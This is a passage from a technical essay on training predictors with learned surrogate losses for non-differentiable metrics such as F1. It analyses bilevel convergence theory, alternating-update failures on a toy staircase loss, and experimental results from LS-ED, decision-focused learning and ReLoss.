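| Resting point of the alternation | $\nabla_\alpha \hat{\ell} = 0$ | $\nabla_\beta \mathcal{L} = 0$ |
| Stationary point of the bilevel problem | $\nabla_\alpha \hat{\ell} + (d\beta^*/d\alpha)^\top \nabla_\beta \hat{\ell} = 0$ | $\nabla_\beta \mathcal{L} = 0$ |

Zenati, Muir and Youcef-Toumi (2026), in *A Fast and High-Accuracy Finite-Time Sliding-Mode Algorithm for Computing Local Stackelberg Equilibria*, make the same distinction for smooth games, where the leader's condition uses the total derivative, not the partial gradient alone. They warn that gradient methods based on best responses may diverge, cycle or stop at points that are not Stackelberg equilibria. Their own method reached a valid local equilibrium in all 500 nonconvex trials, but at every step it inverts a matrix with one row and one column for each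 parameter of both players. For the A9A predictor and its surrogate, that matrix would have more than 250 million entries.

The kind of solution reached depends on whether the leader's update accounts for the follower's response, not on the number of fitting steps. In the toll example, the drivers respond completely and exactly after every change, but the authority still ends at 10 euros because its update leaves out their response.

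In the toll example, the authority needs the information in the indirect term, but in surrogate learning with a good fit, adding that term mostly cancels the useful signal. In the one-score case, every score from 0.5 upwards solves the bilevel problem, but the hypergradient is zero below 0.5 as well, so it does not distinguish solutions from other scores. The alternating algorithm moves the score past 0.5 and never stops, because the slope of $\beta-\alpha$ is $-1$ everywhere.

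The alternation can also settle at a bad solution. If we replace the surrogate with $\beta + (\alpha-0.2)^2$, which also fits exactly at every $\alpha$, the alternation settles at a score of 0.2. The true loss there is 1, so the predictor misclassifies its only example. This is still a mutual best response, because neither the surrogate nor the predictor can improve its own objective while the other is fixed. The surrogate is deliberately contrived, but the definition of a mutual best response allows it.

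### The convergence theorem

Grabocka and colleagues support the procedure with a theorem, and for the proof they refer to *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning*. Let $\beta^{(K)}(\alpha)$ be the surrogate's parameters after $K$ fitting steps at a fixed $\alpha$. The conclusion is that, as $K \to \infty$,

$$\inf_\alpha \hat{\ell}\big(\alpha,\beta^{(K)}(\alpha)\big) \;\to\; \inf_\alpha \hat{\ell}\big(\alpha,\beta^*(\alpha)\big),$$

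and that the sets of minimisers converge in a corresponding sense.

Both sides of this limit assume that the minimum over $\alpha$ has been found. The theorem compares the optimisation problem with a truncated fit to the one with a complete fit, and does not involve the predictors that Algorithm 1 produces. The toll road meets every assumption of the theorem when tolls are limited to between 0 and 10 euros, but alternating updates still lead to the wrong toll. So the theorem would not establish that the algorithm converges even if its assumptions held for surrogate learning, and most of them do not.

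**Continuity.** The theorem requires $\mathcal{L}$ to be continuous in $\alpha$ and $\beta$ together, and also Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its rate of change is bounded. $\mathcal{L}$ fails both requirements because it contains the true loss, which jumps. In the five-score example, $1-F_1$ drops from 0.5 to 0.2 when the lower positive's score reaches the threshold. If the surrogate's value there is 0.4, the fitting error jumps from 0.1 to 0.2. Averaging over a finite set of batches makes the jumps smaller but does not remove them. The theorem also requires $\alpha$ to stay in a closed, bounded set. Algorithm 1 does not enforce this, but the constraint would be easy to add.

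**A single best surrogate.** For every $\alpha$, exactly one $\beta$ must minimise the fitting objective. Neural networks violate this condition because swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the parameters but not the function. Even the small surrogate in the experiments allows about $10^{78}$ such rearrangements. These are harmless in practice because they all have the same slope. The damaging kind of non-uniqueness occurs in the one-score case, where $\beta-\alpha$ and $\beta+\alpha$ match the same true loss but move the predictor in opposite directions.

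One recent approach makes the inner solution unique again by treating it as a function instead of a list of weights. El Khoury, Vaiter and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks*, study inner problems in which a network has more parameters than training examples. Many sets of weights can then be optimal, but the function that minimises a squared loss over a space of functions is unique. The researchers bound how close a gradient method gets to a stationary point. Part of the bound shrinks with the number of outer steps, while another part depends on the error of the estimated inner solution and remains however long the outer training runs.

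In their setting, the outer variable changes the targets of the inner regression but leaves the distribution of its inputs fixed. In surrogate learning, however, $\alpha$ changes the inputs, which are the predictor's scores. Uniqueness among functions would also create a serious problem here. If the surrogate could be any function, and the scores varied continuously over a population, the unique best surrogate would be the true loss, including its steps, and even the direct term would be zero. The method requires either a surrogate that is somewhat too smooth to fit perfectly or training batches sparse enough that a smooth function can pass through all of them.

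**Unlimited fitting steps.** The fitting steps must converge to $\beta^*(\alpha)$, uniformly over $\alpha$, as their number grows. The experiments use ten per round. With Adam at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, ten steps move each weight by roughly $10^{-4}$ at most, which is far from a complete refit. A few steps may still be enough for the surrogate to keep up with the predictor, because the surrogate starts each round from its previous weights and the predictor also changes slowly. This is plausible, but the theorem does not address it.

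**The surrogate's minimum.** Finally, the conclusion concerns the lowest value of $\hat{\ell}$, not of $\ell$, so it could hold even for a family of surrogates too crude to follow F1. If the fitting error is at most $\varepsilon$ at every $\alpha$, a predictor that minimises $F$ has a true loss within $2\varepsilon$ of the best possible. But this guarantee requires a good fit across the whole range of predictors, and Algorithm 1 fits the surrogate only around the current one.

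### What newer bilevel theory can prove

Most guarantees for bilevel gradient methods assume that the inner objective is strongly convex, so that it has one minimum that moves smoothly with the outer variable. Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2025), in *Bilevel gradient methods and the Morse parametric qualification condition*, weaken this assumption. They require the inner objective's matrix of second derivatives to be invertible wherever the inner gradient is zero, for every value of the outer variable. The inner objective can then have several local minima, which move smoothly as the outer variable changes and never merge, split or disappear.

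Under this condition and some assumptions on smoothness and growth, they analyse a method that takes $k$ inner gradient steps from the previous inner solution and then one outer step. They prove that for a large enough finite $k$, with high probability over the random start, the method stays close to one branch and, for small outer steps, approaches the stationary points of the outer objective along that branch. Near a valley floor, the inner error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step, so a moderate $k$ can reduce it substantially when the valley is steep. The tracking argument needs this kind of result, although it guarantees only a locally best inner solution.

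It still does not cover Algorithm 1, because the outer step in Bolte and colleagues' method differentiates through the inner steps and so includes an approximation of the indirect term. Their inner objective must also be three times continuously differentiable, which rules out the absolute difference and the jumps. Many networks also fail the invertibility condition. With the common rectified-linear neurons, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the function unchanged, so the minima form continuous curves along which the second derivative is zero.

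Differentiating through a fixed number $k$ of fitting steps may not repair the algorithm if the surrogate's starting weights are also trained on the outer objective. Bolte and colleagues show that the resulting problem has the same stationary points, up to a smooth change of coordinates, as minimising the outer objective freely over both variables, so the inner problem in effect drops out. For a learned surrogate, this would mean choosing $\beta$ to make the reported loss small, with no connection to the metric, and an adjustable output constant could lower that loss without limit. The failure may take many steps to appear, since they also prove that a run that starts near a well-behaved bilevel solution stays there for a number of steps that grows exponentially with $k$.

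An inner gradient of zero also does not guarantee a local minimum. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Solve Bilevel Optimization with Nonconvex Lower Levels, We Need Second-Order Stationarity*, illustrate this with the outer objective $(x-2)^2+y^2$ and the inner objective $\tfrac14 y^4 - \tfrac12 xy^2$. For positive $x$, the inner objective has minima at $y=\pm\sqrt{x}$ and a local maximum at $y=0$. The lowest outer value at the minima is 1.75, at $x=1.5$. A method that checks only the inner gradient can instead settle at the maximum, where $x=2$ gives an outer value of 0. Four existing methods in their comparison failed to escape such points. Their algorithm, PROBE, escapes them by perturbing the inner variable. They prove that it converges at a rate of $T^{-2/5}$ in the number of iterations $T$, with a locally optimal inner solution.

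PROBE also follows a form of the full hypergradient, but any such guarantee would be weak here because these theorems only establish convergence to stationary points of the outer objective. When the surrogate fits exactly, almost every predictor is a stationary point, including the untrained one, so a hypergradient method could satisfy its guarantee without moving from its starting point. The situation is worse for general bilevel problems. Bolte and colleagues note that the outer objective is typically discontinuous and that no efficient test can certify even approximate stationarity.

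### A game with a guarantee on the true rates

Another approach is to drop the bilevel formulation and design the game so that its equilibrium is meaningful. In *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018) train classifiers subject to constraints on rates, such as labelling at least 80% of examples positive. Such a rate counts threshold crossings, so its gradient is as useless as F1's.

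The usual method for constraints adds each one to the objective with an adjustable weight $\lambda_i$. One player chooses the model $\theta$ to minimise the sum, and an opponent raises the weights of violated constraints. Replacing the rates by smooth versions throughout would make the sum differentiable, but the solution might then satisfy the smooth constraints and violate the real ones. Cotter and colleagues use the smooth versions only where a gradient requires them. Let $g_0$ be the ordinary training objective, $g_i$ the true constraint function, which is positive when the model violates the constraint, and $\tilde{g}_i$ its smooth proxy. Leaving aside how they normalise the weights, the players' objectives are

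$$\theta \text{ minimises } \; g_0(\theta) + \sum_i \lambda_i\, \tilde{g}_i(\theta), \qquad \lambda \text{ maximises } \; \sum_i \lambda_i\, g_i(\theta).$$

The derivative of the second sum with respect to $\lambda_i$ is $g_i(\theta)$, so the $\lambda$-player does not need to differentiate a rate. If the model labels 74% of examples positive when the constraint requires 80%, the weight goes up, whatever the proxy's value.

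Because the two sums differ, one player's gain is no longer the other's loss. *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (2018) introduced this proxy-Lagrangian game and notes that one cannot expect to find its Nash equilibrium efficiently. The algorithm instead aims for a semi-coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker condition on the whole sequence of play. It requires that, in hindsight, the $\theta$-player could have gained almost nothing by using any single model throughout, and the $\lambda$-player almost nothing by following any rule of the form "wherever I chose this, choose that instead".

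Cotter and colleagues use this condition to derive a solution that is nearly optimal and nearly satisfies the original, non-differentiable constraints. The solution is a random mixture of saved models. For each example, the classifier draws one of these models and uses its prediction. With $m$ constraints, a mixture of at most $m+1$ models is enough. The proof assumes an oracle that can solve the $\theta$-player's optimisation problem, but in practice they use stochastic gradient descent instead. They also test single, deterministic models, which have no guarantee.

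In both games, one player has access to the true quantity and the other to a smooth substitute. The $\lambda$-player increases the weight on a constraint when the model violates it, so the constraints cannot remain badly violated at equilibrium. The surrogate network in Algorithm 1, by contrast, only learns to reproduce the true loss. Once it accurately predicts a high loss, its objective is met, and if its slope at that point is zero, the predictor stops updating too.

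*Optimizing Generalized Rate Metrics through Game Equilibrium* (2019) extends the approach from constraints to metrics that combine several rates. It uses three players, and only the $\theta$-player optimises a surrogate. Play converges to an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium, which yields an approximate solution to the original problem. But the bound compares the result with the best value of the surrogate objective rather than that of the metric, so a loose surrogate still weakens the guarantee.

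## Why do the two objectives pull against each other?

Grabocka and colleagues attribute the conflict to a surrogate that is accurate only near the predictor's current outputs. That is one cause, but there are three others. A surrogate that closely fits a step function is flat in most places, where it gives the predictor little or no gradient. Fitting the surrogate to the true loss's values does not determine the surrogate's gradients, which are all the predictor uses. Finally, updating either network changes the other's objective, so training may never converge. More frequent refitting helps with only some of these problems.

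### A straight line fitted to a staircase

The following example is new and does not come from any of the papers discussed here. A predictor has one parameter, $\alpha$, and its true loss is

$$\ell(\alpha) = \begin{cases} 1 & \alpha < 1,\\ 0 & 1 \le \alpha \le 1.5,\\ 0.5 & \alpha > 1.5. \end{cases}$$

The predictor starts at $\alpha = 0.8$, so it has to rise by at least 0.2 but by no more than 0.7. The surrogate is a straight line. To fit it, we take values of $\alpha$ spread evenly from $0.8-w$ to $0.8+w$, look up the true loss at each, and choose the line with the smallest mean squared error. The half-width $w$ stands for the variety of predictions in the surrogate's training data. (In Algorithm 1 the variety comes from different batches at a single $\alpha$, but there too a narrow range of scores crosses few steps of the true loss.)

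With $w = 0.1$, the window runs from 0.7 to 0.9 and the true loss is 1 throughout, so the best line is the constant 1. This line fits the loss exactly, but its slope is 0, so the predictor doesn't move.

With $w = 0.5$, the window runs from 0.3 to 1.3 and takes in part of the valley where the loss is 0. The height of the best line at the centre of the window is the average true loss, which is 0.7 because 70% of the window has a loss of 1. Its slope is the covariance of $\alpha$ and the loss divided by the variance of $\alpha$, or $-0.105/0.0833 = -1.26$:

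$$\hat{\ell}(\alpha) = 0.7 - 1.26\,(\alpha - 0.8).$$

This surrogate gives the current predictor a loss of 0.7 when its true loss is 1, but it slopes in the right direction. Suppose the predictor now takes steps of 0.1 times the slope while the line stays fixed.

| Steps taken | α | Surrogate | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.926 | 0.54 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.052 | 0.38 | 0 |
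| 3 | 1.178 | 0.22 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.304 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.430 | −0.09 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.556 | −0.25 | 0.5 |

The true loss is 0 after two steps but rises to 0.5 after six. The surrogate falls by the same amount, about 0.16, at every step, whether the true loss stays the same, drops or rises. By the fifth step it is below zero, which the true loss can never be. This is a small example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target.

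### A close fit is flat where the predictor needs a slope

As the previous section showed, a surrogate that matched the true loss for every predictor would bring back the original staircase. The same difficulty arises in decision-focused learning, which trains a predictor to make predictions that lead to good decisions, even if they are less accurate. *Decision-Focused Learning without Differentiable Optimization* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a program that picks whichever of two agents, A and B, has the lower predicted disutility. The true disutilities are 0 for A and 1 for B, and the decision loss is the true disutility of the agent picked.

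If the predictor outputs 0.9 for A and 0.2 for B, the program picks B and the decision loss is 1. A small change to either number still leaves B lower, so the gradient is zero and training cannot correct the mistake. Shah and colleagues conclude that, although the goal is to minimise the decision loss, "we don't want to fit it perfectly".

Their alternative for this case is the difference $\hat{y}_A - \hat{y}_B$. Its derivative is always 1 with respect to A's prediction and −1 with respect to B's. Four steps of size 0.1 turn 0.9 and 0.2 into 0.5 and 0.6, and the program picks A. If training continues, the two predictions diverge to minus and plus infinity, so they make no sense as estimates of cost, but the decision remains correct.

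The difference approximates the decision loss poorly. For perfect predictions it equals −1, while the decision loss is 0, and it has no lower limit. Fitting a surrogate to the decision loss would produce a much flatter function instead.

Shah and colleagues want a loss to be faithful to the decision problem, to have a useful gradient everywhere, and to be convex in the predictions so that training cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global. They describe these three properties as "in tension", because faithfulness limits how far one can alter the loss to get the other two.

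A little smoothing is not always enough to satisfy both objectives. *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (Mandi, Mahmutoğulları and colleagues, 2025) gives a one-dimensional example. The task is to choose a quantity $w$ between 0 and 1 that minimises the cost $yw$, using only a prediction of $y$. The true $y$ is 4, so the right choice is $w = 0$, and any positive prediction leads to it. A negative prediction leads to $w = 1$, which costs 4 more than the right choice. This excess cost is the regret.

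Adding a penalty $\tfrac{\mu}{2}w^2$ to the cost smooths the problem, so that the optimal $w$ rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the prediction falls from 0 to $-\mu$. With $\mu = 6$, a prediction of −3 gives $w = 0.5$ and a regret of 2, with a usable slope of −2/3. A prediction of −8 still gives $w = 1$ and a regret of 4, with a slope of 0. Raising $\mu$ to 600 would restore a slope there, but only of about −0.007, and it would reduce the smoothed regret to 0.05 even though the unsmoothed regret is 4.

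Mandi and colleagues find the same pattern in simulations in which a program picks the most valuable of 5 to 100 items. They measured the distance between the smoothed and original solutions as the sum of absolute differences over all items. The distance was 0.000 at a smoothing strength of 0.5, 0.089 at 1.05, and 1.165 at 5. The gradient of the regret vanished at every strength below 1, where the smoothed solution was practically the same as the original.

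They therefore recommend a separate surrogate loss even when software can differentiate the smoothed regret directly. For the prediction of −8, one of their surrogates, a contrastive loss, equals 12, three times the true regret, but has a slope of −1. On shortest-path, knapsack and facility-location problems, training on either of two such surrogates consistently gave lower regret on test data than training on the regret itself. Both surrogates were designed by hand, so the results are evidence about flatness, not about learned surrogates in particular. They still count against the idea that a loss closer to the metric must be better to train on.

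### Matching values does not fix the gradients

In the one-score example from the previous section, two surrogates fitted the true loss exactly but moved the predictor in opposite directions. A very small error in value can also reverse the slope. Adding a small ripple, $0.01\sin(500\alpha)$, to the line fitted to the staircase with $w = 0.5$ changes the surrogate's value by at most 0.01, which would hardly affect a fitting objective. But the ripple's slope varies between −5 and 5, so it reverses the line's slope of −1.26 in many places.

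Neural networks seldom learn such a regular ripple, but a similar problem can easily arise when a prediction has many components. If the predictions in the training data vary in only a few directions, the fit doesn't constrain the surrogate's slope in the other directions. Those slopes depend on the network's architecture and initial weights, but the predictor still follows them.

Patel, Hodaň and Matas (2020), in *Learning Surrogates via Deep Embedding*, tried to control the gradients as well as the values. Their main task is reading a word in a photograph, with edit distance as the true loss, and they call the learned version LS-ED. A network $h$ turns the predicted word $z$ into a list of 1,024 numbers and does the same with the correct word $y$. The surrogate is the distance between the two lists:

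$$\hat{e}(z,y) = \lVert h(z) - h(y)\rVert_2.$$

When the prediction is exactly right, the two lists coincide and the surrogate is zero, whatever the weights of $h$. To train $h$, Patel and colleagues minimise

$$\big(\hat{e}(z,y) - e(z,y)\big)^2 + \lambda\left(\left\lVert \frac{\partial \hat{e}(z,y)}{\partial z}\right\rVert_2 - 1\right)^2,$$

where $e$ is the true edit distance. The left-hand term is an ordinary fitting objective. The other is a gradient penalty, a device from the training of generative adversarial networks, in which two networks also train against each other. It is smallest when the surrogate's gradient with respect to the prediction has length 1, so it discourages both flat stretches and very steep ones. The price is some accuracy, because an exact copy of a flat stretch has a gradient of length 0.

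The staircase example shows that the penalty sets the length of the gradient but not its direction. With $w = 0.1$, the true loss is 1 across the whole window, so the exact fit is flat. With $\lambda = 0.1$, there are two best lines, with slopes of −0.97 and +0.97, and each has a typical error of about 0.06 in value. Their training losses are identical, but one leads the predictor into the valley and the other leads it away. The direction has to come from data in which the true loss varies.

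Patel and colleagues recognise that bounded gradients are not enough, and judge the gradients by whether the predictor improves. They compare three sources of training data for the surrogate: a random generator independent of the predictor, the predictor's own outputs, and a mixture of the two. For edit distance, the generator takes a word from a text corpus and randomly adds, deletes and substitutes characters so that small and large distances are equally common.

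The LS-ED paper describes the results of this comparison in words. Training the surrogate on the generator's data alone gave a poor approximation, which the paper attributes to a mismatch between the generator's words, made of definite characters, and the recogniser's output, which gives a probability for every possible character. Training it on the recogniser's outputs alone gave a good approximation, but the resulting surrogate did not improve the recogniser. Only the mixture gave a good approximation and also improved the recogniser. The average error in the estimated edit distance dropped below 0.2, and the total edit distance on seven test sets fell by 10% to 40% for one recogniser and by 2% to 21% for a stronger one.

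The numbers for all three sources come from their other task, locating words with rotated boxes. The surrogate for that task approximates intersection over union, the area shared by the predicted and true boxes divided by the total area they cover. All the models started from the same detector, which had finished training on a standard loss. The detector's original recall comes from Patel's thesis.

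| Surrogate's training data | Error in the surrogate's value | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No surrogate (original detector) | – | 71.21% | 84.71% | 77.37% |
| Random generator | High | 66.97% | 84.71% | 74.81% |
| Detector's own outputs | About a tenth as large | 70.92% | 86.60% | 77.98% |
| Both | About a tenth as large | 76.79% | 84.93% | 80.66% |

The surrogate had similar errors in value whether it was trained on the detector's outputs alone or on the mixture, but F1 rose by 0.6 points with the outputs alone and by 3.3 with the mixture. The fit to the detector's outputs cannot explain that difference. Patel and colleagues suggest that a surrogate trained only on the model's outputs overfits to them and generalises poorly to others. This would explain how good values can come with poor gradients, since a gradient step takes the model to outputs it has not yet produced.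 The table gives one figure per setting and no measure of variation between runs, so the 0.6-point gain could be noise.

Later work complicates the explanation. *FEDS* (Patel and Matas, 2021) returns to edit distance and filters out examples that are hard for the surrogate. According to Patel's thesis, the surrogate trains only on the recogniser's own outputs, the source that had failed a year earlier, and the recogniser learns from an example only if the surrogate's estimate is within 0.25 of the true edit distance. This method reduced the total edit distance across all the test sets by 11.2%, from 4,079 to 3,623. The older method, with mixed data and no filter, reduced it by 6.05%, to 3,832.

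Training on the model's outputs therefore does not always make the gradients useless. Patel also finds that the surrogate fails on a large fraction of examples, so many of its values in the earlier experiments were inaccurate despite the low average error. Some apparent problems with the gradients may have been problems with the values.

The gain may not come from filtering alone, because the recogniser's loss also changed. The new loss is $\min(|\hat{e}-e|,\,0.25)$, which shrinks as the estimate approaches the true distance from either side. If the surrogate puts the distance at 0.9 when it is really 1, a step that reduces this loss raises the estimate, whereas a step that reduces the surrogate's value lowers it.

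### The predictor leaves the region where the fit is good

In the staircase example, the line with $w = 0.5$ was fitted only to data up to $\alpha = 1.3$. The predictor left that range at the fourth step and passed the jump at 1.5 two steps later. The fit contained no information about the jump, because the jump lay outside that range.

Shah and colleagues call the underlying difficulty a chicken-and-egg problem, because fitting the loss requires outputs from a predictor that was itself trained on the loss. They avoid this by assuming that the predictions will end up close to the true labels. For each training example, they add random noise to the label, compute the decision loss at many such points, and fit a small separate loss to the results.

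They then tested whether accuracy near the labels was what mattered for decision quality. The test problem is to choose two of five websites for an advertisement, using predicted click rates, so that as many users as possible click at least once. They fitted five forms of learned loss around the labels, then measured the error of each there and on the outputs of the predictor trained with it. Decision quality is 0 for random predictions and 1 for perfect ones.

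| Error near the true labels | Error on the predictor's outputs | Decision quality |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0096 | 0.0086 | 0.92 |
| 0.0106 | 0.0191 | 0.85 |
| 0.0094 | 0.0222 | 0.80 |
| 0.0104 | 0.0448 | 0.58 |
| 0.0092 | 0.0558 | 0.50 |

All five forms fit about equally well near the labels, and the one with the lowest error there led to the worst decisions. Across the five forms, decision quality correlates only weakly with the error near the labels (0.17), but almost perfectly and negatively with the error on the predictor's outputs (−0.997). Shah and colleagues report that a straight line through the points for decision quality against error on the predictor's outputs reaches a decision quality of 1 at zero error.

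The comparison covers only five forms on one problem, and the averages have wide margins of error. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because a loss with misleading gradients could push the predictor towards strange outputs where the loss's values are inaccurate too, which would produce the same table. The result therefore supports the view that a surrogate has to be accurate on the outputs the predictor actually produces, but it doesn't show whether a surrogate fails because it is accurate over too narrow a range or because its gradients are misleading.

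*Relational Surrogate Loss Learning* gives a toy case where the harm is more direct. It fitted a surrogate to a limited number of values of a metric, and the metric got worse as it trained on the surrogate. To fix this, it matched the order of the values instead of the values themselves, but at first the gradients vanished or exploded.

### Each update changes the other problem

Updating the predictor gives the surrogate new inputs to fit, and updating the surrogate changes the function the predictor descends. The two updates do not reduce a common quantity, so progress on one objective can undo progress on the other.

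We can see this in the staircase example by keeping $w = 0.5$ and, after every six predictor steps, refitting the line as accurately as possible around the new $\alpha$.

| Refits so far | α | New slope | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | −1.26 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.556 | +0.74 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.112 | −1.13 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.788 | +0.50 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.488 | +0.68 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.081 | −1.24 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.823 | +0.44 | 0.5 |

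The parameter swings back and forth without settling, even though every refit gives the best line for its window and every predictor step moves down the current line. At the second refit, the parameter is inside the valley, where the true loss is as low as possible. But the new window reaches back to where the loss is 1, so the new line slopes downwards to the right, and following it takes the parameter out of the other side of the valley.

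If we refit after every step instead, $\alpha$ approaches 1.37 and stays there, with a true loss of 0. Refitting every three steps also works, but $\alpha$ no longer settles if we refit only every four. The slope is constant between refits, so six small steps amount to one step six times as long. A smaller learning rate would therefore help as much as more refits. The right balance is harder to work out with two networks that are each only partly trained.

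The moving surrogate also makes training hard to monitor. With a refit after every step, the predictor's first step lowers the surrogate from 0.70 to 0.54, and the refit raises it to 0.57. At the resting point the surrogate is 0.32, although the true loss is 0. A rise in the surrogate can mean that the predictor has got worse or that a refit has corrected an error in the surrogate, and one can only tell which by checking the true loss.

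### Would more frequent refitting be enough?

Grabocka and colleagues propose optimising both networks together, which is a reasonable answer to two of the problems. With frequent corrections, the predictor is less likely to leave the region where the fit is good, and the two networks are less likely to overshoot each other. In the staircase example, refitting after every step removes both problems.

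Experiments give some support for continuing to update the surrogate while the predictor trains. On the IJCNN dataset, the predictor had a $1-F_1$ of 0.549 when trained against the frozen universal surrogate and 0.081 when trained against the refined surrogate, which kept updating. However, the two surrogates also differed in their training data, so we can't tell from this comparison how often the surrogate needs to update.

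Refitting the surrogate does not fix its flatness. With $w = 0.1$, a thousand refits at $\alpha = 0.8$ all produce the same horizontal line. More fitting can even flatten a flexible surrogate, since extra steps on a narrow set of predictions bring it closer to the exact fit that has no slope.

A wider window restores the slope but introduces another error, which refitting does not remove either. The table shows where the predictor ends up when we refit the line after every step.

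| Half-width w | Slope at α = 0.8 | Final α | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −1.26 | 1.37 | 0 |
| 1.0 | −0.53 | 1.72 | 0.5 |

With a half-width of 1, the line averages over so much of the staircase that it becomes level outside the valley. From this starting point, the half-width must be more than 0.2 for the predictor to move, and less than about 0.71 for the line to become level inside the valley. Those limits depend on where the jumps are, which nobody knows in advance for a real metric.

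Refitting the surrogate also does not settle which way its gradients point if the new data are of the same kind as the old. The sampling comparison by Patel and colleagues is the most useful evidence here because they alternated between training the surrogate and the predictor throughout. They did this both when the surrogate trained on the model's outputs alone and when it trained on a mixture of those outputs and random examples. With the model's outputs alone, repeated updates kept the edit-distance surrogate accurate but did not improve the recogniser. Adding random examples did improve it, because they supplied comparisons that the recogniser's own outputs did not contain.

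Shah and colleagues do without refitting altogether. They fit each loss once, before the predictor trains, and build the slope into its shape. The simplest form is a weighted squared error,

$$\sum_l w_l\,(\hat{y}_l - y_l)^2,$$

with positive weights $w_l$ learned from the decision loss. It has its minimum at the true label and slopes towards it from everywhere else, however flat the decision loss may be.

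A loss still needs the right shape to have the right slope. In one test, the task was to pick the most useful of 50 resources, and the weighted squared error gave a decision quality of −0.93, far below random choice. Overestimating the best resource does no harm, but this loss penalises overestimates and underestimates equally. A version with separate weights for the two scored 0.96. Shah and colleagues also tried a neural network with no built-in shape as the loss. It scored 0.96 on the same problem and 0.81 on the advertising problem, but only −0.11 on choosing a portfolio of shares, where ordinary squared error scored 0.32. They attribute the low portfolio score to the network's lack of convexity.

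## How can the surrogate be fitted so that its gradients stay useful?

Shah and colleagues get useful gradients by restricting the loss to a shape chosen in advance, which works only if that shape suits the task. Other methods change what the surrogate learns about the metric, or the region in which it learns it. ReLoss trains the surrogate to match the order of the metric's values, and ZeroGrads fits it to a smoothed version of the true loss around the current parameters. The adaptive-surrogate method learns only how the metric depends on a few hand-designed losses, and MetricOpt supplements training on an ordinary loss with a learned estimate of the metric.

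### Fitting the order instead of the values

*Relational Surrogate Loss Learning*, which introduces a method called ReLoss, argues that a surrogate only has to put models in the same order as the metric, because a metric is for comparing models. If a lower surrogate value always went with a better metric value, every decrease in the surrogate would improve the metric, even if the two values didn't match.

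The fitting objective is Spearman's rank correlation. Take $n$ batches of predictions, and let $a$ be the list of the surrogate's values on them and $m$ the list of the metric's values, where higher is better. Replacing every value by its rank in its own list gives $r_a$ and $r_m$, and

$$\rho(a,m) = \frac{\text{Cov}(r_a, r_m)}{\text{Std}(r_a)\,\text{Std}(r_m)}.$$

Training pushes $\rho$ towards $-1$, where the surrogate falls every time the metric rises. Metric values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 with surrogate values of 30, 8, 7 and 0 give $\rho = -1$, because only their order matters. Ranks change in jumps, so the researchers compute them with a differentiable approximation to sorting, whose error they found negligible.

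Because $\rho$ depends only on ranks, multiplying a surrogate by 1,000 leaves $\rho$ unchanged but makes every gradient 1,000 times longer. ReLoss therefore uses LS-ED's gradient penalty, which pushes the length of the gradient towards 1.

The training data resemble the mixture that worked best for Patel and colleagues. With probability $p$, a batch comes from a generator of random outputs and labels. Otherwise it comes from a checkpoint, a copy of a predictor saved partway through training on an ordinary loss. The checkpoints supply realistic outputs from several stages of training, and the generator adds outputs that no checkpoint produced.

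After this the surrogate stays frozen, and new predictors train on it as they would on cross-entropy. Fitting the surrogate for image classification took half an hour on one graphics card. The researchers then used the same weights for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. This is possible because the surrogate for accuracy takes only the score of the correct class as input and averages the results over examples. The same design prevents it from matching accuracy exactly. If the correct class has a probability of 0.4, the prediction is right when two other classes have 0.3 each, but wrong when one other class has 0.6.

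### What the ReLoss experiments found

Part of the evidence for fitting ranks comes from the toy experiment in the previous section, where training on a surrogate fitted to the metric's values made the metric worse. The "metric" was a neural network with random weights and a single output. There was no predictor, so gradient descent adjusted the input data directly. A surrogate fitted to the order of the network's values gave a much better result, and gradient descent on the random network itself gave the best.

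That last comparison was possible because a random network, unlike F1, has a usable gradient. The toy experiment therefore separates approximation error from the effects of flatness, and the surrogate fitted to values failed even though its target had no flat steps. The test is harsh, though, because a random network is unusually hard to approximate from a few values, and freely adjustable inputs can move in more directions than a trained predictor's outputs.

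On real tasks, ReLoss agreed with the metric's ranking more closely than the ordinary loss did, and the metric improved slightly. The table reverses the sign of the rank correlations, so 100% means perfect agreement. PCK is the share of body joints a model locates within a set tolerance, and BLEU measures the overlap between a translation and a reference.

| Task and metric | Rank correlation, ordinary loss | Rank correlation, ReLoss | Metric, ordinary loss | Metric, with ReLoss |
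|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (ResNet-50), accuracy | 95.66% | 98.40% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Human pose estimation, PCK | 46.71% | 86.04% | 85.0% | 86.1% |
| Question answering (BERT-base), F1 | 78.68% | 84.63% | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| English–Romanian translation, BLEU | 70.14% | 75.68% | 29.24 | 30.07 |

These scores are from 2022, on networks that were already standard then, so the differences matter more than the absolute scores. On CIFAR-100, mean accuracy over five runs rose from 73.61% to 74.15%, with standard deviations of 0.11 and 0.14. Rank correlation rose by far the most for pose estimation, by 39 points, but PCK rose by only 1.1 points, and by 0.6 points with a stronger pose network.

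In most of these experiments the predictor trained on the sum of ReLoss and the ordinary loss. With ReLoss alone, accuracy fell to 93.82% on CIFAR-10 and 75.9% on ImageNet, below cross-entropy's 94.32% and 76.5%. It stayed ahead of cross-entropy only on CIFAR-100, at 73.91%. Progress with ReLoss alone was fast at first, then slowed or reversed. The researchers suspect that the surrogate misjudges some examples and traps the predictor in a local minimum. The ordinary loss may also help by keeping the predictor's outputs close to those covered by the checkpoints, which were trained on the same loss.

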